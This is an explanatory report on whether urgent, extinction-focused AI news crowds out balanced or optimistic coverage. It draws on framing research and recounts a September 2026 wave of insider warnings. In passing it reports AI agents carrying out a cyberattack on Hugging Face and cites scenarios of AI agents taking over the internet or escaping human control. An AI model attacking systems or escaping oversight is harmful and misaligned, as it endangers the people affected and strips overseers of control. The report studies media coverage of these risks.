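# Urgency in AI news coverage and whether it crowds out optimistic and balanced accounts

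## What is urgency framing, and what would count as crowding out?

Urgency framing means presenting a problem as imminent and needing action now. In news about artificial intelligence (AI), the problem is usually a danger. For example, a reporter writes that AI systems may soon escape human control, or that governments have only a few years left to regulate them. The argument over such coverage grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and a new wave of warnings in September 2026 added to it.

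Many of these warnings concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics complain that the warnings crowd out other subjects, meaning that those subjects get less attention as a result. The best-known version is the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, those that AI already causes or is starting to cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Other critics think the warnings hide good news about AI or leave no room for people with moderate views. Two older ideas from communication research, framing and agenda setting, help state these complaints precisely.

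### Frames and agendas

A frame is the aspect of a subject that a report selects and stresses to suggest how to understand it. The standard account, *Framing* (Entman, 1993), lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, identify its cause, judge the people involved, and recommend a remedy. A report may do only some of these.

Suppose a company releases an AI system that writes software. One reporter covers the release as a story about jobs, in which employers are cutting costs and the government should pay for retraining. Another covers it as a story about control, in which companies are racing each other and regulators should slow them down. Both reports can be entirely accurate. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied something similar in real coverage. They used language models to extract the moral of each AI story from 12 English-language news outlets, and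 grouped the morals into narratives of caution (risk, regulation, harm) and innovation (progress, efficiency, growth). About half of the articles fit neither group.

Stressing one aspect means playing down others. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the experimenters described the safer program as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same program as letting 400 people die, 22 percent did. In this sense every frame crowds something out of its own text. The broader complaint about AI coverage is that urgent reports draw attention away from other subjects in other articles, in readers' minds or in government. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone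 who read it.

Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a candidate in the 1968 presidential election. They asked each voter which two or three things the government should concentrate on, and coded the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The emphasis that major news items gave to each issue correlated at 0.967 with the emphasis voters gave it. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that a correlation does not prove influence, but they thought influence was the most plausible explanation because few voters had any other way to follow the campaign.

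For AI, agenda setting would mean that people come to rank AI risks roughly by how much their news sources cover them. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found that right-leaning American outlets reported most on malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones reported most on its socioeconomic and environmental risks. Testing for agenda setting would also require polling readers on which AI risk matters most. If agenda setting is at work, the two readerships should differ in the same way as the coverage.

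The boundary between the two ideas is loose. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research expanded from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes, which brought it closer to the study of framing. With AI, the distinction affects what one should expect. If readers think of extinction and biased hiring software as separate issues, the two may compete. If readers file both under "AI", a warning about extinction could raise the salience of the whole subject, biased software included. (Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. It can change while the level of worry they report stays the same.)

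### What a warning can convey

A headline about danger can convey that a harm is severe, that it is likely, that it is near, or that someone must act now. Take an invented story in which engineers test an AI system on a simulated power grid, and the system finds a way to switch part of the grid off. An editor could choose any of these headlines:

| Headline | What it conveys | What could still be true |
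|---|---|---|
| "AI attack on grid could black out whole country for weeks" | Severity | The odds are one in a million, and the danger is decades off |
| "AI attack on grid more likely than not, engineers say" | Likelihood | The attack would cut power to one town for ten minutes |
| "First AI attack on grid could come by spring" | Nearness | The attack is improbable and would do little damage |
| "Grid operators must start replacing controllers now, engineers say" | Need for action | No attack is possible for 20 years, but the replacement takes that long |

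Nearness and the need for action are the easiest pair to confuse. A formula from climate science separates them. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, define an emergency, E, as

E = p × D × τ / T

where p is the probability of the bad outcome, D is the damage, τ is the time people need to react to an alert, and T is the time left in which they can still prevent the outcome. The product p × D is the risk, and the ratio τ / T is the urgency. If operators have 20 years before an attack becomes possible and need 20 years to replace their controllers, the ratio is 1 and they cannot afford any delay. If the attack could come in six months but the fix takes a day, the ratio is about 0.005. The nearer danger is much the less urgent. When the ratio rises above 1, people have lost control of the outcome. Nobody has agreed units for the damage done by human extinction,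 so the formula is of little use for calculating anything about AI, but it does keep the four quantities apart.

A danger can also be severe without being likely, and a call for action can rest on either its severity or its likelihood. The title of the philosopher Huw Price's paper *Big bang, low bar* (2024) is his slogan for the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A scientist may therefore demand action on a danger she considers unlikely, so her demand does not show that she expects the disaster.

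Urgency does not require a threat. Wilson and Orlove (2019), in *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?*, distinguish language about time pressure from the word "catastrophe", which stresses only the size of the effects. They add that an urgent situation may be an opportunity. For example, a politician who argues that the country must build data centers before its rivals do is using urgency in favor of AI. A researcher who codes "urgent" and "optimistic" as opposites will therefore misclassify some stories.

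Headlines combine these messages in different ways. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) quotes several. "AI could 'kill all humans' within next decade, researchers warn" combines severity with nearness, but only the word "could" indicates likelihood. "Could AI pose a serious threat to our existence?" raises severity but gives no date and doesn't call for action. "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down" describes a present danger and calls for action, so it is the only one of the three that fully fits urgency framing.

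Studies of "doom" coverage mostly do not separate urgency from other messages about danger. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (2023), Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 into themes. The largest, "Impending Danger", had 248 headlines, or 37 percent. It included both imminent damage and severe consequences, so the 37 percent does not measure urgency. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) had the same problem with survey questions in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their first study asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They realized that the answers might mix likelihood with impact, so their later studies asked about each separately. Even then, the likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so a respondent who expected a disaster in 2050 would have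 had to give it a low score.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a survey experiment by Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang, tests the effect of nearness separately from the other components of urgency framing. A survey experiment shows randomly chosen groups different texts and compares their answers. In this one, three groups read about job losses from "transformative AI", with a timeline of 2026, 2030 or 2060.

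### Where displacement could happen

Urgent coverage could take news space, audience concern, or policymakers' time away from other accounts of AI. A study that *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarizes proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. If existential risk is treated as the urgent narrative, it could displace roughly three things: attention to present harms, moderate views, and optimism about benefits. Since each could be displaced in the news, among the audience, or among policymakers, there are nine possible claims of crowding out, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

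Moderate views are the hardest of these to count, because they have no obvious vocabulary for a coder to search for. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who felt that stories about AI presented it as either a threat or a miracle cure. They thought stories about everyday matters, such as housework or care for the elderly, were missing. If they are right, optimism crowds out moderate accounts as readily as alarm does. However, Chubb and colleagues did not count the stories, so this evidence rests on the scholars' impressions.

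In the news, displacement means that outlets run fewer stories about subjects such as AI's benefits than they would have run without the warnings. Space is scarce. McCombs and Shaw noted that a newspaper of their day used only about 15 percent of the material available to it. A researcher could test for displacement by comparing outlets that covered a warning prominently with similar outlets that did not, or by looking at weeks when an unrelated event pushed the warning off the front page. It also matters which stories the editors dropped, because warnings that replaced stories about trade or football would not have reduced coverage of other AI subjects.

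A survey experiment is the natural way to test for crowding out in audience concern. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines about existential risk, showed others headlines about immediate risks or benefits, and gave a control group no headlines. The distraction hypothesis predicts that people who have just read about extinction will express less concern about present harms than the control group. The result can depend heavily on whether the survey uses ratings or rankings. A respondent can rate everything as more concerning, but she can only move one item up a ranking by moving another down. Present harms may therefore lose salience in the ranking even if she is as concerned about them as before.

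Experiments on newspaper readers can't show whether urgency crowds out other subjects from policymakers' time. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effect on individual concern as separate from the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Evidence of crowding out would be a regulator that moved staff from discrimination cases to loss-of-control scenarios after a run of warnings, or a legislature that dropped a hearing on child safety to make room for one on extinction. Counting hearings on extinction would not be enough, since a legislature can add hearings without canceling any. Theories of limited attention imply that policymakers must eventually spend less time on something, but not that it will be another AI subject.

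### Why shares and counts can point in opposite directions

Most evidence about news space comes from content analysis, in which researchers code a sample of news items by fixed rules. The results are easy to quote selectively. Suppose that 100 AI stories appear in one month and 300 in the next, and that each story belongs to one category only:

| Type of story | First month | Second month | Growth in number |
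|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 10 (10%) | 90 (30%) | 9 times |
| About benefits | 50 (50%) | 120 (40%) | 2.4 times |
| Other | 40 (40%) | 90 (30%) | 2.25 times |
| All | 100 | 300 | 3 times |

A critic can correctly report that benefits fell from half of the coverage to two-fifths while the urgent share tripled, and a defender can correctly reply that the press published 70 more stories about benefits than the month before. Which figure matters more depends on how people read. Someone who reads ten random AI stories a month will see about five on benefits in the first month and four in the second, while someone who seeks out every story on medical AI may well find more to read than before.

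Neither figure shows that the warnings caused anything. Among the non-urgent stories, benefits account for 50 of 90 in the first month (56 percent) and 120 of 210 in the second (57 percent). That share would hold steady if editors had simply added the warnings to their other coverage. But the warnings could also have displaced some stories about benefits. If reporters had not been busy with the warnings, editors might have published 150 stories about benefits in the second month, 30 more than they did. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to estimate how many stories about benefits would have been published that month without the warnings.

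An outside event, such as a major product launch, may also have driven both kinds of story by giving reporters new benefits to describe and new dangers to warn about. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses this reasoning against the claim that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment. A simpler explanation, it argues, is that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which then led to more concern about existential risk. Jumps in volume like the one in the example do happen. Roe and Perkins found five times as many headlines in May 2023 as in January.

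Newsroom habits can also produce a high share of warnings. Piper and Pearman found that cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American coverage of AI than in coverage from China, India and the Middle East. The gap fell to 5.0 points after they adjusted for the generally negative tone of the North American articles. North American stories on other subjects were even more negative than those about AI, so much of the caution may have little to do with AI.

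Another weakness of both shares and counts is that they treat all stories as equal. Entman criticized coders who add up positive and negative messages without asking how prominent each one is. McCombs and Shaw had dealt with part of this problem by separating major items, such as a front-page lead or one of the top three stories on a broadcast, from minor ones. The table above would look the same whether the 90 urgent stories led the front pages and the 120 on benefits ran in the business section, or the reverse.

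## How did warnings about AI come to lead the news?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" (Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). The letter was a full example of urgency framing because it called for immediate action. Its concerns included propaganda and lost jobs as well as extinction.

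On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no date, probability or plan, so it conveyed little besides severity, but it was short enough for reporters to quote in full. It came too late in the month to explain much of the jump in British headlines that Roe and Perkins counted in May 2023.

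Warnings continued to make general news in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. That September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in October the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public letter that said the world was "in peril", and not only from AI. When a second Anthropic researcher quit in September, The National ran a Bloomberg story, *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), that presented his message as the latest in a series.

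### September 8 to 16, 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. On Tuesday, September 8, he announced on X that he had resigned, writing that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate but did not accuse either of faking it. According to Coxon, researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. In a second post, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That post had 24.1 million views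 when it appeared in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026).

The widely repeated figure of 10 percent comes from Evan Hubinger, not Coxon. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend). He replied on September 9 that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* credited the estimate to a safety researcher and the talk of gambling to a departing employee, but other outlets did not distinguish between the two men.

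By September 10, other well-known researchers had joined in. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), so reporters now had a dispute to cover as well as a resignation. Some coverage was calmer. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) consulted security specialists, who argued that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

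The story grew again on Saturday, September 12, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, quoted the essay and added, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he agreed, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said "the details need working through." The same day, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

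President Trump's position hardened within about a day. On Sunday he accepted that AI needed some regulation, gave no specifics, and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On Monday, September 14, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax in a string of posts on his Truth Social network. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him as writing "I am the Hoax Buster" and denying that robots would be "marching into our Cities". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, also quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That afternoon Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience over speakerphone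 that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats had asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. By Wednesday, September 16, AP reporters were writing about the obstacles to a slowdown (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026) and a split in the industry (ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Within eight days, the story had largely shifted from whether AI might kill everyone to who should regulate it.

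The warnings behind all this differed a good deal in content:

| Who | What could happen | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on what AI developers believe | AI kills everyone | "Could"; no figure | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10 percent | Within ten years |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | "Very near term" |
| Amodei | A swarm of AI agents takes over the internet | "Could"; no figure | 6 to 12 months |

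Amodei gave the most precise date, but for the mildest outcome. He put the damage from his internet scenario at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which is enormous but far short of extinction. A reporter who combined Hubinger's outcome with Amodei's date would produce a warning that neither man gave. Even the similar phrases "end of the decade" and "within the next decade" refer to dates about six years apart.

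### The same day on NBC, ABC and CBS

On September 14, the three big American broadcast networks had much the same material. On NBC's morning program *Today*, co-host Savannah Guthrie opened with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the leading developers of AI wanted a slowdown and believed "humanity itself is at risk." She asked Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic how worried people should be, and he answered, "Extremely worried." On ABC's *World News Tonight*, anchor David Muir opened with Trump rejecting "new and dire warnings about AI" while three rival companies agreed that it was time to slow down.

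These quotations come from WFMD's *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a Fox News column that a Maryland radio station reposted. The columnist wanted to show that the networks were spreading panic, and so had good reason to pick their most dramatic seconds. The quotations are therefore better evidence of how the programs opened than of what followed. The column dates Muir's introduction to September 15, but it may have aired a day earlier, because NewsBusters, a website of the conservative Media Research Center, complained about a Muir introduction on the same subject at 1:11 a.m. on the 15th.

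If Fox transcribed Muir correctly, Muir also misattributed the "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in a decade" to "a former AI researcher", a description that fits Coxon or someone much like him. The estimate came from Hubinger, a senior employee who was staying in his job and was in effect criticizing his own company's readiness. A viewer could easily discount the estimate if they thought it came from someone who had quit.

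In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, the NewsBusters critic Bonilla (2026) accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears" and credited CBS with letting viewers decide for themselves. Stories on CBS's website support this description of the network, although they are an imperfect guide to its broadcast. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) treated the day's events as a policy dispute. Another story, about falling technology shares, included a video of Amodei. According to the video's title, he wanted a slower pace but did not think people needed to panic.

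NBC presented the day mainly as a danger, ABC as a clash between the president and the industry, and CBS apparently as an argument with two sides. The networks differed much more in how they framed AI than in how prominently they covered it. Bonilla himself calls AI the "consensus top story" of the evening newscasts. In agenda-setting terms, CBS viewers received much the same signal about the importance of AI as ABC viewers did, with less alarm. One evening is also not a reliable guide to a network's coverage. Two weeks later, when a White House meeting on AI ended without new regulations, *We Are DOOMED* (Houck, 2026), published on the same website, accused both ABC and CBS of a meltdown.

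### Why newsrooms favor urgent stories

Journalists choose stories by rough criteria that researchers call news values. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill's *What Is News?* (2001) lists ten, based on British newspapers, including bad news, surprise, magnitude, powerful people, and follow-ups to stories already running. The September warnings met all five. The AP reporters pointed to surprise when they wrote that leading voices in AI rarely agree, so "it's no wonder it captures attention" when they do. Follow-ups help keep a wave of coverage going, and each warning made the next event easier to report. Hubinger's reply was news because of Coxon's post, and Trump's reply was news because of the executives' statements. Good news is also on the list, but a hospital's gradual improvement at reading scans with AI gives editors no particular day to lead with it, whereas a resignation does.

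Competition for clicks gives online editors another reason to lead with warnings, though the measured effect of negative wording is small. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Claire Robertson and colleagues, 2023) analyzed an archive from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for each story by showing them to visitors at random. The archive's roughly 105,000 headline versions had drawn 5.7 million clicks from 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and positive words lowered it. Because readers clicked only about 15 times per 1,000 views, an extra negative word added roughly one click for every 3,000 views.

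A large site would still want those clicks. But the experiments ran between 2013 and 2015 on a site known for uplifting stories. Sad words attracted readers, while fearful words slightly put them off. Headlines about AI doom are mostly fearful, so the study is better evidence that bad news in general attracts readers than that AI doom does.

Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, argues that doomsday stories let media companies chase clicks "without actually challenging wealth and power". Investigating how an insurer uses AI to deny claims takes documents and lawyers and may antagonize the insurer, while quoting a post on X costs nothing. This is a plausible account of the costs, but Bode doesn't compare what newsrooms spent on each kind of story.

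Reporters also depend heavily on the companies. All four people in the table above either work in the field's small safety community or have worked at a leading AI company, and only the companies can examine their unreleased models. A journalist who hears that a model is dangerous has few independent people to ask. Bode's complaint that Coxon and others gave "zero evidence" is partly fair, because the posts that made headlines contained forecasts and beliefs but no data. But he weakens it by describing Coxon's fear as one of software that has already "gone sentient", when Coxon's most quoted posts were about a race toward superintelligence and did not mention sentience. Amodei has proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with badges and company laptops. This might give reporters more independent sources, if the evaluators were free to talk to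 the press.

Some critics suspect that donors worried about AI also influence coverage by paying for some of the reporting. The best-known program belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays to place reporters in established newsrooms as fellows. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has also spent heavily on research into catastrophic risks from AI. Tarbell says that donors have no say in what fellows report and that editors at the host newsroom assign and edit the stories. These rules should stop donors from altering articles, but people who already worry about AI may still be more likely to apply, and a newsroom with a free AI reporter will probably still run more stories about AI of every kind. Donor money is a poor explanation for the coverage in September 2026, when outlets with very different owners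 and politics, including Fox, covered the same posts within days of each other.

### Why insiders sound the alarm

The simplest explanation is that the people giving the warnings believe them. Coxon gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry. Hubinger kept his, but told the public that his employer had no plan for the problem he works on, though this was awkward for an employee to say. The July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, which Amodei cited in his essay, also gave them a recent reason for alarm. Coxon claimed that public statements understate the fear, because executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press and speak more frankly in private. If that is true, reporters who quote them are passing on a toned-down version. The forecasts could still be wrong, because sincere people can share a mistake, especially if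 they work in the same few offices. Hubinger also presented his number as a personal view.

People who sincerely expect a disaster usually try to prevent it, and advocacy explains some things about the warnings that belief alone does not. It helps explain why Amodei attached a list of proposals to his essay, ranging from evaluators inside companies to an international "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. It may also explain why Coxon said on Fox News that Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China. An advocate who thinks only the American president can negotiate such a deal has an obvious reason to flatter him on a channel he watches, though Bode takes the remark as a sign that Coxon is unreliable. The best case for advocacy is that voters cannot weigh a danger that only insiders know about. But advocates gain from choosing the most alarming date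 they can defend, and *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a Time magazine article, shows how readily such language passes into headlines.

Trump's allies went further and alleged coordination. David Sacks, an influential AI adviser to Trump, had already spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the panic was a "psyop" (a psychological operation) timed for the midterm elections, which were less than two months away. Some legislators did see an advantage in the issue, but the public sequence of events looks more like people reacting to each other than like a plan. Musk competed with both Altman and Amodei, and the leading companies rarely agreed.

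### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

The commercial explanation has attracted the most attention, and Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, gives a careful version of it. He does not deny the danger, but argues that a warning can be "alarmist and advertising" at once. AI companies have spent vast sums on an unproven business, and they need investors and customers to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Warning that AI could end civilization makes it sound that powerful. As Serazio puts it, an AI that can do that "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks warnings have this effect whether or not the speaker intends it, so Coxon's insistence that "this is not a marketing stunt" does not rebut his argument.

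Others make stronger claims. Ball (2026) argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. According to Bode, the story helps the companies by exaggerating what their software can do, preparing the ground for laws that protect them from competitors, partly distancing executives from their own decisions, and distracting the public from other problems. Protective laws are central to the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the regulator to serve its interests. For example, a rule that every advanced model must pass months of outside testing would inconvenience OpenAI but might put a start-up out of business.

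The warnings did the companies some harm, which counts against the idea that they were good business. The Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 1 percent on the Monday after the executives' statements, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The AP attributed the fall to concern that a slower AI buildout could mean fewer sales of advanced chips and building materials. OpenAI put off its share sale. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also angered the president, whose administration had already tried to label Anthropic a security risk and had temporarily banned one of its models. The warnings also helped politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

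Some of these costs are weaker evidence than they look. The one-day fall of 1 percent was small, and it affected listed companies such as chipmakers, while OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed. Altman's account of the delay may be true, but a company can have several reasons for postponing a share sale and mention only the most creditable. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, in which case the modest losses in September helped it avoid larger ones. A month after Coxon's resignation, Serazio wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic were eyeing a trillion-dollar share sale, so the talk of extinction had not ended those plans.

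The proposals give the capture theory some support. Amodei wanted the leading companies to agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from the government. In most industries, competitors who agreed to slow down together would be in trouble with antitrust authorities. Sacks proposed a fair test when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, adding that if they waited for the government, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The companies partly complied by promising to admit evaluators without waiting for a law. But admitting evaluators is not the same as slowing down, and twelve days after Amodei's essay Bode wrote that nobody was actually pacing anything. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He and Sacks were on the same side, but their objections conflict,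 since companies would have little reason to seek rules that would ruin them.

Serazio's milder claim, that warnings advertise AI whatever the intent behind them, is harder to test because almost any warning would fit it. One check is his own study of more than seventy AI commercials, which found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If fear sold software, one might expect the companies to use some of it in their advertisements. Huang also complicates the claim, because as head of Nvidia he profits from AI spending more than almost anyone, yet he has called AI's risks overblown. Commercial interest can produce reassurance as well as alarm, so an executive's stake in AI does not by itself predict which of the two a reporter will hear. Commercial interest explains the companies' choice of remedies better than it explains why Coxon left or why Hubinger agreed with him.

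## How much AI coverage is urgent or alarming?

Judging by published counts, most AI coverage is not alarming. Stories that stress AI's benefits usually outnumber those that stress its harms, and warnings of extinction make up a small share. However, the share of negative stories rose sharply in early 2026. The main studies measured things related to urgency, such as negative tone or mentions of extinction, but not urgency itself, and the results depend heavily on which measure the researchers chose.

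### From product news to "Impending Danger"

Before ChatGPT, a common criticism of AI coverage was that it followed the industry's lead and played down the risks. *An industry-led debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found much to support this in British news, where companies' products and announcements were the leading subject and people from industry were the leading sources. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy, and extinction was not among the topics either group stressed.

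Research on other countries mostly had similar findings. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that the volume of AI news had grown strongly and that most of the coverage was positive and focused on economics.

British headlines gave more space to danger after ChatGPT's release, and Roe and Perkins classified 37 percent of the headlines in their sample under "Impending Danger". Some headlines also promised solutions to society's problems, and they found no strong split between left- and right-leaning papers. The 37 percent figure probably overstates how common warnings of danger are in AI coverage generally, because editors write headlines to attract attention and the study period included the open letter that called for a pause in AI development.

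### Everyday stories in three American newspapers

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied whole articles instead of headlines. It sampled 208 articles about AI from July 2021 to June 2022: 100 from The Wall Street Journal, 60 from The New York Times and 48 from The Washington Post. Three graduate students coded each article by hand for 40 variables, including whether it stressed benefits or costs. Agreement between the coders was high, generally above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

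Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. The Journal was the most positive, with more than twice as many articles stressing benefits as costs. Half of the Post's articles stressed costs. Even so, Vicsek and colleagues describe the overall tone as cautious, because reporters seldom made grand promises about AI and more often wrote that it had fallen short of earlier promises.

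The most common complaint was that AI did not work well enough, and about 53 percent of the articles mentioned its shortcomings. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. One of those few, a piece in the Post, suggested that people "might finally have spawned something we cannot govern".

About 90 percent of the articles focused on the present. Only five were mainly about the future, and four of those stressed benefits. Articles solely about the present were more negative, with 48 percent stressing costs and 39 percent stressing benefits. Stories about everyday AI were the norm in these newspapers, which partly contradicts the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed, who thought such stories were missing from public debate.

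Tone varied with the people quoted. Articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion stressed benefits 71 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for articles that quoted nobody with such a stake. Of the 32 articles that quoted former employees of technology companies, 56 percent leaned toward costs. Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, fits that older pattern, but Amodei and Altman do not, because by September 2026 the heads of AI companies were also giving warnings. A quotation from industry is therefore a less reliable sign of an upbeat story than it was in 2021.

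The sample ends five months before ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do far less, and research on the period that followed is divided. Vicsek and colleagues cite two studies that suggest more emphasis on risk and one, by Karanouh (2023), that argues positive coverage still dominated. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, also studied the Times and the Journal and found that effects on society and the economy were the most common subjects. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* identifies existential risk as one of five main fears in that year's American coverage, alongside disinformation, job losses, algorithmic bias and environmental costs. This list does not show how much of the coverage discussed existential risk.

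### Where extinction ranks among the harms

The best available figure comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, dating from January 2022 to October 2024. OpenAI's model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarized any negative ones. This left 16,312 articles that named at least one harm. The model then sorted the harms into categories, using definitions that two of the researchers had developed by coding 1,060 examples themselves. One article could count toward several categories:

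| Category of harm | Examples | Share of articles naming a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
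| Environmental | Carbon emissions, loss of biodiversity | 1.9% |

Existential risk came fifth of the six, at roughly 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of all those the team collected. An article needed only to mention the risk to be counted, so the share mainly about extinction must have been smaller. But the team's search terms also covered subjects such as driverless cars and speech recognition, where few readers would expect any mention of extinction. A sample restricted to articles about the most advanced AI models would probably give a higher figure.

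GPT-4o also made many mistakes, scoring 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of relevant items it caught with the share of its choices that were correct. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six of their 12 categories in which it caught at least 70 percent of the items that human coders had put there. If it missed three in every ten articles on existential risk and wrongly included none, the true share would be about 10 percent of articles naming a harm, or 4 percent of the whole collection, which is still a small minority.

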